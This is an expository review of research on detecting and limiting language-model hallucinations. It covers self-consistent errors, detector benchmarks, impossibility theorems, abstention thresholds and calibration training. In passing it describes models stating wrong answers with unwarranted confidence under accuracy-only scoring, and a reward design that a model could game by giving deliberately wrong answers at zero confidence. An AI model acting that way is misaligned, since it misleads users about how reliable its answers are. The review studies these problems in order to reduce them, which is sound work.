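### Errors that the model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Hexiang Tan and colleagues have a model answer a question once by always picking the most probable token, then sample fifteen more answers with some randomness. They call a wrong first answer a self-consistent error only if all sixteen answers mean the same thing. Otherwise, the error is inconsistent. Some self-consistent errors look like popular misconceptions or easily confused ideas. For example, one answer named aluminium instead of magnesium as the lightest widely used structural metal, a mistake that appears on several websites. Another gave a new moon instead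 of a full moon as the phase when the earth is between the moon and the sun.

As models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. These results come from science and trivia questions given to five Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion. All of these models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for the most capable models today.

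Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on the two kinds of error separately. The errors in one test set were all self-consistent, and those in the other were all inconsistent. The two sets matched in their number of wrong answers and in their number of right answers. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two sets of questions, calculated from the reported results.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
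|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy fell from nearly the best score to slightly worse than guessing. Much of this drop was inevitable, because the test selects errors that show no disagreement, and semantic entropy measures disagreement. Correct answers sometimes vary, so they can look more suspect than these errors. The drops for P(True) and the probes are more informative, because the selection used neither signal. Even the best probe was clearly worse at catching errors that a model repeats.

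### How much of the gap is circular?

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the real difficulty from the circular part. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which start with a masked answer and fill in its tokens over many steps. Each model answered 200 to 1,050 questions from each of three datasets, three times per question. The researchers counted a hallucination when none of the three replies contained the right answer. They called it a "ghost" if at least two replies agreed and "flickering" if all three differed. In one ghost, LLaDA answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays.

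A detector based on disagreement between replies had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 on flickering errors and 0.34 to 0.55 on ghosts. The researchers treat this result as only descriptive, because the detector's score was almost the same quantity they had used to sort the errors into groups. They then kept the groups fixed and tried other scores. The gap in AUROC shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29 when the score measured differences in the wording of the full replies, and to between 0.08 and 0.26 when it measured differences in their meaning. Ghosts were harder to detect in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

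These measures were still computed from the same three replies used to sort the errors. For LLaDA, Darshan and colleagues therefore collected eighteen replies to each of 150 questions, using nine to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. The average gap in the wording measure was 0.31 on trivia questions (TriviaQA), 0.14 on questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) and 0.07 on questions about specific entities (PopQA). On PopQA, the gap in the meaning measure shrank to 0.02. Repeated errors are therefore probably harder to detect, but by less than the raw comparison suggests, and how much harder varies with the questions.

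A still stricter test gave a classifier only information about how LLaDA's or Dream's confidence changed while the model filled in a single answer, with no other replies to compare. Ghosts were again harder to detect in all six comparisons, although the difference was statistically significant in only four. The AUROC on ghosts was 0.60 to 0.79, so the history of one answer contained some evidence of an error that the model would repeat. Ordinary language models don't produce this kind of history, because they write each token only once.

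Ghosts made up 16 to 77 per cent of a model's hallucinations. This share depends heavily on how a program decides that two answers match. When answers had to entail each other to count as a match, LLaDA's share of ghosts on PopQA fell from 65 to 20 per cent. The share also depends on the model. LLaDA and Dream, both diffusion models, got 347 of the same questions wrong. On 181 of them, LLaDA repeated an error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. When asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, whereas Dream gave three different wrong answers.

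### Errors that depend on the prompt

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested how sixteen open models' answers to eight sets of questions change with the prompt. They varied the prompts mostly by shuffling the answer options or the worked examples. They call it "prompt multiplicity" when different prompts give a model about the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

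Accuracy can hide much of this variation. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat was right about 35 per cent of the time, and its accuracy barely changed between prompts. Yet its answers to about 60 per cent of the questions changed under at least one prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct had nearly the same accuracy, but its answers changed on only 31 per cent of the questions. A question counts if even one prompt changes the answer, so adding more prompts can raise these figures but never lower them.

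Ganesh and colleagues also used a less sensitive measure, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts would get the same answer. They called an answer consistent if that chance was at least 0.8, which roughly means the model gave the same answer to nine prompts out of ten. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, were consistent by this standard. Far more of the errors on Med-HALT varied with the prompt. One Med-HALT question asks how to treat a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B picked different drugs as the order of the options changed, while the Instruct version always picked tetracycline, which is risky in pregnancy. Asking again in a different way would reveal the first model's error but not the Instruct version's.

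The researchers then tested four simple detectors on three of the datasets. For each model, they compared a detector's average score on right answers with its average on wrong ones, and did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. Across the sixteen models, the averages for consistent and inconsistent answers differed significantly in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and dataset, and those for right and wrong answers in 6.

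Correctness also made a difference in half of the cases, so Ganesh and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the detectors pick up consistency and not correctness. The evidence for it is clearest on TruthfulQA, where none of the four detectors significantly separated right answers from wrong ones. The experiment compared averages, which don't show how well a detector sorts individual answers, and it left out newer detectors and free-text answers.

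Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made more of their answers consistently right. It also turned many consistent errors into varying ones, because different wordings of a question retrieved different passages. A detector that rephrases the question might catch these errors, whereas repeating the question in the same words would retrieve the same passage each time.

### Asking a second model

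Different models often repeat different mistakes, so a second model might help detect the errors of the first. Tan and colleagues tested five other models on the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5 7B. Each model repeated between 5 and 14 per cent of those errors on trivia questions, and between 13 and 29 per cent on science questions.

They then gave the first model's question and answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with the original probe's. This raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different ones. The combined score also slightly improved the detection of inconsistent errors, which remained easier to detect than self-consistent ones.

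The choice of second model made a large difference. For Qwen2.5 7B on trivia, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors only from 0.866 to 0.871. A Llama model of the same size raised it to 0.883, and Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.951. The small Llama's advantage over the small Qwen suggests that using a model with different training helps. The much bigger gain from the 70-billion-parameter model probably comes largely from its greater knowledge.

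This method is the most convincing improvement in detecting self-consistent errors. It requires labelled answers for training, access to the internals of both models, and one pass of the second model over each finished answer. But anyone who can run a 70-billion-parameter model could ask it the question instead. The method could also miss a misconception that both models learned from the same websites.

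### Testing how fragile an answer is

In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) suggest that, within a single model, small changes to the weights hardly affect a fact learned from many contexts, whereas a memorised mistake depends on the weights' exact values. Testing this directly takes a lot of computation, so they instead add random noise to the numbers that represent the question inside the model and measure the effect on the gradient, which describes how the weights would have to change to make the answer more probable.

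If g is the gradient for the original question and g′ the gradient for the noisy one, the score is

$$S = \|g\|\,\bigl(1 - \cos(g, g')\bigr)$$

The score is the length of the original gradient multiplied by one minus the cosine of the angle through which the noise turns it. A high score marks an answer as suspect. For example, a length of 2 and a cosine of 0.5 give a score of 1, while a length of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.9 give 0.05.

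Liew and colleagues tested the method on questions where five sampled answers largely agreed, using two Llama models and three datasets. It had the highest AUROC of the seven methods every time, ranging from 0.70 to 0.78, though its lead over the next-best method varied from 0.005 to 0.118. Semantic entropy scored 0.58 to 0.71 on these questions, well above its average in the test of self-consistent errors, so the sampled answers may still have varied somewhat in meaning.

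The theory behind the score is weaker than the results. It assumes that the gradient for the original question is zero, but then the score would be zero for every answer. In practice, the gradient tends to be longer when the model gives its answer a lower probability, so the score partly measures ordinary confidence. Measurements of how sharply the model's loss curves around an answer give more direct support. The curvature was on average 2.5 times as large for repeated errors as for facts.

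The method needs access to the weights and two gradient calculations per answer, which take longer than running the model. It works best when the answer is a name or another short entity. Liew and colleagues also warn that it may flag rare but true facts, because the model may have memorised them in the same fragile way. They consider this reasonable caution in high-stakes uses, but users are least able to recognise a false warning when the fact is rare.

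### Matching the detector to the cause

Repeated errors can have different causes, so a detector that works on some may fail on others. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four causes. The model may lack the fact, have learned a false one, or waver between several lines of reasoning. It may also have the right knowledge but follow a misleading association in the prompt, the failure that Hu and colleagues studied with questions about scientists.

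Their own detector targets errors caused by misleading associations. In one example, the prompt describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars, and the model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The correct answer is Stewart, because Clapton played with the All-Stars, but the model picks Clapton. The detector removes the phrase that most affects the choice and measures how much each remaining phrase matters. If "Warner Bros. Records" caused the error, the clue about the All-Stars should have the most influence once that phrase is removed. If the model had correctly picked Stewart because of that clue, removing the clue would leave neither musician clearly favoured. A classifier learns these patterns from labelled answers.

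The table compares the AUROCs of this detector and others on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The activations row shows the best of three detectors in each column.

| Detector | Scientists | Trivia | Maths word problems | Reading and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing key phrases | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Activations | 0.657 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.869 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
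| Semantic entropy | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |
| Checking both candidate answers against evidence | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.506 | 0.526 |

No detector was best on every test. The evidence check nearly always succeeded on the questions about scientists, where it had their full profiles, but it was close to guessing on the tests that involved calculation. On the maths problems, combining key phrases with another type of signal scored 0.821, better than any single detector.

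The four causes don't explain this ranking very well. Removing phrases should work best when the prompt is misleading. But the method did best on trivia, where the researchers attributed only 11 per cent of errors to misleading prompts, and worst on maths, where they attributed 47 per cent. They suggest that in maths the interference is spread over many steps, so no single phrase is responsible. They also assigned the causes afterwards, with different rules for each dataset, and warn against comparing the percentages too closely. Whatever the explanation, a detector needs testing on the kind of question it will face.

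Removing phrases also takes a lot of computation. With ten phrases, testing each one alone takes ten passes through the model, and testing every remaining phrase after each removal takes another ninety. Tong, Bai and colleagues reduced the computation by first ranking the phrases by the model's attention or gradients, which lowered the AUROCs in the table by at most 0.006. The method also needs a rival answer to compare with the model's own. The questions about scientists come with two candidate answers, one of which is right, but ordinary questions don't. For the maths and reading tests, another language model generated the rival answer.

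### Flaws in how researchers score detectors

A detector's AUROC depends on which replies count as errors. Many tests count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a detector can score well by flagging replies that already warn the reader. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers, 25 confident wrong answers and 25 replies of "I don't know". A detector gives the "I don't know" replies its highest scores but can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.75 if "I don't know" counts as an error, and 0.5 if those replies are excluded.

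This happens in practice. Kim and colleagues re-tested fourteen methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using trivia and hard factual questions. The table shows results for the seven methods that detect hallucinations from uncertainty, in the setting where some of the prompts used to classify errors let the model answer "I don't know".

| Type of wrong reply | Share of wrong replies | Average detector score | Missed by detectors |
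|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses uncertainty | 32% | 0.57 | 31% |
| Confident, but some rewording gives the right answer | 64% | 0.42 | 36% |
| Confident, and no rewording gives the right answer | 4% | 0.42 | 50% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to replies that were not hallucinations, and missed an average of 50 per cent of the most persistent confident errors, though results varied widely between detectors. These persistent errors are a broader category than self-consistent errors, because the model's answers may vary as long as none is right. When no prompt offered "I don't know" as an option, the detectors missed the two types of confident error about equally often, at 34 and 36 per cent.

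In the same experiments, detectors that read internal activations did best on errors that no rewording could fix, while those that looked for uncertainty in the text did worst. This agrees with the finding that probes outperform semantic entropy on self-consistent errors. The categories are easy to mix up. In the study of ghosts, when researchers asked for the religion of St George's Cathedral, Llama replied three times that there were several such cathedrals and it could not determine the answer, and the researchers counted this as a repeated hallucination.

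The way a test marks answers can also distort a detector's score. Some tests mark an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shares five of its six words with the correct sentence, while a long but accurate reply may share only a small fraction of its words with a one-word reference. If a test marks long answers as wrong for this reason, a detector that merely flags long answers will seem to work. In a 2025 re-evaluation of detectors, Denis Janiak and colleagues criticised marking by word overlap and found that simple rules based on answer length could rival complicated methods.

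Marking mistakes don't seem to explain why repeated errors are hard to detect. Darshan and colleagues re-marked 1,214 of LLaDA's ghosts with an automated test of meaning and found only 6 correct. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, a language model marked the answers by meaning instead of by shared words, and the detectors still did much worse on self-consistent errors.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

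There might be a limit that no detector could overcome, even with better tests and signals. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) looked for such a limit in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* by allowing the detector unlimited time and computing power. They define a "language" as the set of all statements that are true in one possible world. The detector has a numbered list of languages, one of which describes the real world, but it isn't told which one.

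The detector receives true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether a statement belongs to a given language on the list and whether the model outputs that statement. After each new example, it guesses whether the model ever outputs a falsehood. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on, even if it can never determine that it has reached that point.

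Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can learn to recognize hallucinations from examples of true statements exactly when a learner could identify the real language, meaning the set of all true statements, from the same examples. E. Mark Gold introduced this second problem, called identification in the limit, in 1967. A program that has identified the real language can detect hallucinations by comparing more and more of the model's outputs with it. Conversely, if a successful detector exists, a learner can run it on each language in a list of candidates, treating that language as a model's output. The examples eventually rule out any language that lacks a true statement, and the detector eventually rules out any that contains a false one. The learner picks the first language on the list that passes both tests, and eventually this is always the real one.

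Identification is impossible for many lists of languages. Suppose a machine will either work up to some unknown day and then break for good, or work forever. A model outputs "the machine works on day n" for every n. An adversary repeatedly shows the detector the statement about day 1. These examples are consistent with the machine breaking after day 1, in which case the model is hallucinating, so a successful detector must eventually report a hallucination. Once it does, the adversary repeats the statement about day 2 until the detector reports a hallucination again, then moves to day 3, and so on. Every day eventually appears, so the machine works forever and the model was right, but the detector has reported a hallucination infinitely many times.

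Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which each language consists of the multiples of some number, and they wrongly claim that detection is impossible there. A learner can identify the language because the greatest common divisor of the examples seen so far eventually settles on the right number. The error doesn't affect the theorem.

Labelled falsehoods make detection possible. If the detector receives every statement with a correct label of true or false, it can check whether the model outputs any of the statements labelled false so far. It will eventually catch a hallucinating model and will never flag a truthful one. In the machine example, labelling "the machine works on day 8" as false would be enough. The method works for every countable collection of languages, meaning any collection we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

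Neither result establishes how accurate a real detector can be. The theorems concern whether a model ever outputs a falsehood, while a practical detector rates particular answers and can be useful without being perfect. The setting also represents the model only as a set of outputs, which leaves out information that semantic entropy, P(True) and probes all use, such as how often an answer occurs or the network's internal state. An AUROC of 0.9 therefore doesn't contradict the impossibility result.

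The positive result is just as limited in practice. Its detector looks up each labelled statement rather than learning what falsehoods have in common, and it may have to wait indefinitely for a labelled statement that the model outputs. Karbasi and colleagues argue that the theorem helps explain why human feedback is so valuable. It gives a reason to include labelled errors in a detector's training, as the developers of the best probes do, but it doesn't show that a few thousand labels are enough or that the method would still work if some labels were wrong.

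*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) shows that under certain conditions, such as when parts of a model compete over the same fact, the combined answer can't meet four ideal requirements at once and may carry more confidence than those parts justify, even if it is true. Its theorems don't prove that language models must state falsehoods, although people sometimes read them that way.

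## What does withholding flagged answers achieve when the model is miscalibrated?

A detector only ranks answers by how suspect they are. A filter has to use that ranking to decide which answers to withhold, and each correct answer it withholds is a loss. Whether it helps depends on how harmful errors are and on how well its score, or the model's own confidence, matches the probability that an answer is correct. A filter will usually have errors to remove, because pretraining makes some almost unavoidable.

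### Why pretraining produces errors

A model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can't work out a person's birthday from other people's if its training text never gives it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often a pretrained model will get such facts wrong, even if everything in its training text is true.

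The argument relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next item in a series is new roughly equals the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. Then about 20 per cent of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday the model has never seen.

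A pretrained model with generative calibration reproduces the patterns of its training text. If sentences that begin "Ann Smith was born on" nearly always continue with a date, the model will nearly always give a date, even for people it has no information about. A random date is wrong 364 times out of 365, so the model will get about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

Formally, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

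$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The model's error rate is err, and sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to question c, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model departs from generative calibration. For birthdays, |E_c| is 364. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and 100 million examples, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so the error rate is at least 18 per cent minus δ.

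No training method can avoid this, because the correct answers for people absent from the training text might as well be drawn at random after training. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also describes a learner that comes very close to the bound. It memorises every fact it has seen and, for all other questions, gives a random answer as often as the training text gives an answer. This learner has perfect generative calibration, and its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate.

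The birthday result is a special case of a link between generating statements and judging them. A model can be used to classify a mix of true statements from the training text and an equal number of random false ones, by labeling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a generatively calibrated model writes false statements at least about twice as often as this classifier makes mistakes, provided that possible false statements far outnumber true ones. When facts follow no pattern and the model has never seen them, the classifier can only guess and is wrong half the time, so nearly everything the model writes about them is false.

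The singleton rate doesn't account for every error. References to books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, yet models have often made up false ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such references less reliably than a database does. The birthday theorem assumes that each fact is random, has one right answer and can be written in only one way.

In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once in training. They also lowered the rate by deliberately making the model less calibrated. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the total, halved it in some cases.

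### How abstention escapes the bound

A model could avoid the birthday errors by answering "I don't know" for everyone whose birthday it hasn't seen. But its training text gives a date in nearly all of these cases, so the model would no longer match it. Its δ would be about 20 per cent, and the lower bound on its error rate would fall to zero. The 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining.

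*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the bound that did not cover prompts or abstention. Its title is easy to misread because "calibrated" refers to generative calibration. A model that gives every possible birthday a confidence of 1/365 is also calibrated in the ordinary sense, since each date is right that often. It hallucinates only when it picks one date and states it as fact. A model with calibrated confidence in its answers can avoid this, because its confidence shows that any date it picks is almost certainly wrong.

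### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is positive, and the answer is worth giving, when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The threshold t is 0.5 when the penalty for an error is 1 point, 0.75 when it is 3, and 0.9 when it is 9.

The rule requires the true chance of being right, but the model has only its confidence. Suppose the penalty is 3 and a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to a group of answers, of which only 60 per cent are right. If that confidence were accurate, each answer would earn 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points on average. In fact, each earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, so the model would do better to abstain. Underconfidence can lose just as many points. A model that gives a confidence of 0.6 to answers that are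 right 90 per cent of the time will abstain and give up an average of 0.6 points per question.

Miscalibration does no harm here if the confidence and the true rate are on the same side of the threshold. With a penalty of 1, the overconfident model is right to answer and earns 0.2 points per question.

Kalai and colleagues found that leading models break the rule. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and told them how the answers would be scored. The models abstained more often when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

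One likely reason is that most tests set the penalty for a wrong answer at zero. The threshold is then zero too, so a model should guess however little it knows. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. The next table shows how two small OpenAI models did on SimpleQA, and how one of them did when told to make its best guess.

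| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports a similar contrast from an earlier run, with error rates of 75 per cent for o4-mini and 26 per cent for GPT-5-mini.

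GPT-5-mini abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered roughly another 62 per cent of the questions, but only about 9 per cent of these extra answers were right, compared with 43 per cent of the answers it gave without being told to guess. Abstaining lowered its accuracy by about 6 percentage points and prevented errors on 56 per cent of the questions.

### Why good ranking doesn't set the threshold

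AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can rank answers well and still be useless with the threshold t. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards for right answers to HotpotQA questions, of which it got 63 per cent right. The probability the model gave to its answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, the best of the seven methods they compared. But its calibration error was 0.36, which implies an average confidence of about 0.99, so a filter with a threshold of 0.75 would let nearly every answer through.

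The ranking is still useful to someone who has labelled answers. They can sort the answers by score and find the score above which at least 75 per cent are right, which might be 0.998. The filter then uses that score as its threshold instead of 0.75.

A threshold found this way can fail when the questions change. Suppose a filter removes 80 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. If 30 per cent of the model's answers are wrong, about 9 per cent of the answers that get through are wrong. On harder questions, where 60 per cent of the model's answers are wrong, the same filter could have the same AUROC, but 25 per cent of the answers that get through would be wrong.

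### A filter that asks twice

Comparing repeated answers doesn't require calibrated confidence. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version on SimpleQA. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the program returned the first one. Otherwise, it abstained. The table shows the results before and after filtering, calculated from the paper's rounded scores, so each figure could be off by about a point.

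| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% |

The filter removed about two thirds of the errors from the first three models but only a third of Claude's. Even without a filter, Claude declined a third of the questions. It had probably dropped many of its least certain answers this way, leaving errors it was more likely to repeat.

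Between about a fifth and a third of the answers that the filter withheld were right, but filtering still improved scores at fairly low penalties for errors. For Gemini, it removed errors on 19 per cent of the questions and right answers on 10 per cent, so it improved the score whenever the penalty for an error was more than about half a point. The break-even penalty was lower for the other models.

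At higher penalties, the filter raised scores substantially, but often not enough to make them positive. With a penalty of 3, an answer is worth giving only if it has at least a 75 per cent chance of being right. After filtering, 87 per cent of Gemini's remaining answers were right, and it would earn an average of 0.34 points per question. GPT-5 would break even, while Grok and Claude would score about −0.09 and −0.26. With a penalty of 9, all four scores would be negative, so a user would have to apply a stricter filter or withhold every answer.

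The remaining errors are mostly wrong answers that the model gave twice. Some are self-consistent errors, which repeated sampling would not expose, and others came up twice by chance. If a model gives a particular wrong answer in 60 per cent of runs, two runs will both produce it 36 per cent of the time. Sampling more answers would catch more of these chance repeats, but it would also withhold more right answers.

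Kalai and colleagues ran this experiment to show a problem with judging models by accuracy. The filter lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy has a reason not to use it. They propose stating the error penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. The next table gives the average scores when 1 point is deducted for each error.

| Model | No filter, penalty not stated | No filter, penalty stated | Filter, penalty not stated | Filter, penalty stated |
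|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Filtering helped Gemini and GPT-5 more than stating the penalty did, while the two helped Grok and Claude about equally. Every model did best with both filtering and a stated penalty. So the models could partly account for the penalty, but comparing two answers gave information that they didn't use on their own.

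Kalai and colleagues also report that their method improved accuracy under an open rubric with no penalty, but the procedure was different because the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. They also acknowledge that users rarely state how confident a model should be before it answers. A model that abstains well when a test specifies the penalty may still guess too often in ordinary conversation.

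### Setting the threshold with labelled questions

The two-answer filter has no threshold to adjust. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) describe a way to choose a threshold that keeps errors below a limit. They point out that earlier studies of abstention usually reported general measures, such as the area under a curve, without explaining how to pick a threshold.

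In the simplest version of their method, a model gives its most probable answer to a question and then ten more answers with some randomness. The score is the number of extra answers that match the first. The program abstains if the score is below a threshold, which it sets using n questions with known answers. It picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where k is the number of wrong answers that would get through on the labelled questions and α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 99 labelled questions and a limit of 10 per cent, at most nine wrong answers may get through. If a threshold of six matches lets through 13 wrong answers and a threshold of seven lets through nine, the program uses seven.

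The 1 added to the numerator counts the next question as an error, as a precaution. If that question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 100. At most ten of the 100 can have wrong answers that get through, so the chance that the new question is one of them is at most 10 per cent.

This argument doesn't require a calibrated score. The score only has to put answers in some order, because the labelled questions determine the cutoff for withholding them. Even a badly overconfident model can therefore have a guaranteed limit on its errors, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, for several reasons.

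The limit on the error rate holds on average over possible sets of labelled questions, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give a bound that holds with high probability. With a limit of 10 per cent and 100 labelled questions, that bound guarantees with 95 per cent certainty only that the error rate is below about 21 per cent, or about 14 per cent with 900 labelled questions.

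The limit also applies to errors as a share of all questions, including those the program declines. If it declines half of them, a 10 per cent limit allows up to 20 per cent of the answers it gives to be wrong. Gemini 3 Pro with the two-answer filter would meet a 10 per cent limit by this measure, although 13 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues chose this measure because their proof requires one that can only fall as the threshold rises. The share of wrong answers among those given can rise if a stricter threshold removes mostly right answers.

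The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the labelled ones, so it doesn't apply to medical questions if the threshold was set with trivia questions. It also doesn't cover each type of question separately. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are easy, with an error rate of 2 per cent after filtering, and 100 are hard, with an error rate of 60 per cent. The overall rate is 7.8 per cent, which is within the limit, but a user who asks only hard questions will get wrong answers most of the time.

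Finally, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge, the method can't detect errors that the model always repeats. The guarantee still holds despite these errors only because the program can abstain. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer all eleven times on 12 per cent of questions. These answers have the highest possible score, so any threshold that lets some answers through also lets all of these through. The program can then meet a 10 per cent error limit only by declining every question.

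Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on Google's 2023 model Gemini Pro. One set of 4,000 questions asked when a person could have visited a place, given other people's sightings of them. With a limit of 10 per cent on wrong answers and 3,200 labelled questions, the program let through wrong answers on 6.5 per cent of questions and declined 11 per cent. When it used the probability of the answer's text as the score instead, it also met the limit but declined 22 per cent. On trivia questions, which have short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

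The number of labelled questions made a large difference. With only 15 and a limit of 10 per cent, the program could not let through a wrong answer to any of them, because even one would give (1 + 1)/16, which is more than 0.1. In that case it declined 58 per cent of questions on average.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately the labelled answers are marked. The researchers checked by hand 100 answers to the questions about sightings and found that a common measure of word overlap had marked 45 of them wrongly. They switched to a language model that compared each answer with the correct one, and it made four mistakes. Even then, they could guarantee only that the true error rate was at most about 5 points higher than the measured one.

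### Training a model to report its confidence

Instead of correcting a miscalibrated model from outside, developers can train it to report better confidences. Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This reward treats a lucky guess like a well-founded answer and an abstention like an error. Damani and colleagues changed it so that the model states a confidence q with each answer and loses its Brier score:

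$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

Suppose an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.6, its average reward is 0.36. If it states 0.9, the average falls to 0.27. In general, when an answer has probability p of being right, stating a confidence of p earns an average reward of p², and stating q instead lowers that average by (q − p)². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

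The reward needs to combine correctness with the Brier score. With the negative Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score could also favour wrong answers, because its penalty, −ln of the probability the model gave to what happened, can outweigh the reward for being right. An answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right, given with an honest confidence of 50 per cent, would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

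Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. In many of these, they had removed some of the passages needed for the answer. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense. The classifier in the table is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

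| Method | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

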